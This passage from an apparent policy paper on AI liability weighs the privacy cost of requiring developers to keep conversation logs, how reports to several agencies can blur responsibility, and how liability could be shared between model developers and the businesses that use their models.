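Privacy is a more difficult objection, because the best evidence of harm is often in people's conversations. The product liability bill would make developers keep records, including logs of their models' behaviour, for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could assume that they would have supported the claim that the product was defective. Such logs could contain users' medical histories and confessions. For studying trends, developers could keep yearly totals and delete the conversations after outside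 auditors had checked a sample. An injured user would then have less evidence to prove causation. One compromise is to delete conversations by default but let users save their own, and require the developer to preserve them once someone reports a serious injury.

Connecting the regimes could also make it less clear who is responsible. If five agencies receive the same report, each may leave the work to the others, as Buzbee's theory predicts. A law could avoid this by making the first recipient responsible until another agency accepts the case in writing.

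Companies can shift responsibility too. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their models. The institute's catastrophe bill would reverse this by exempting those businesses from liability under the act, but a careless business would then have less reason to prevent harm. Its product liability bill would divide the cost according to how much each company contributed to the harm. This fits gradual harms better when the developer controls the model and the business using it sees the users.
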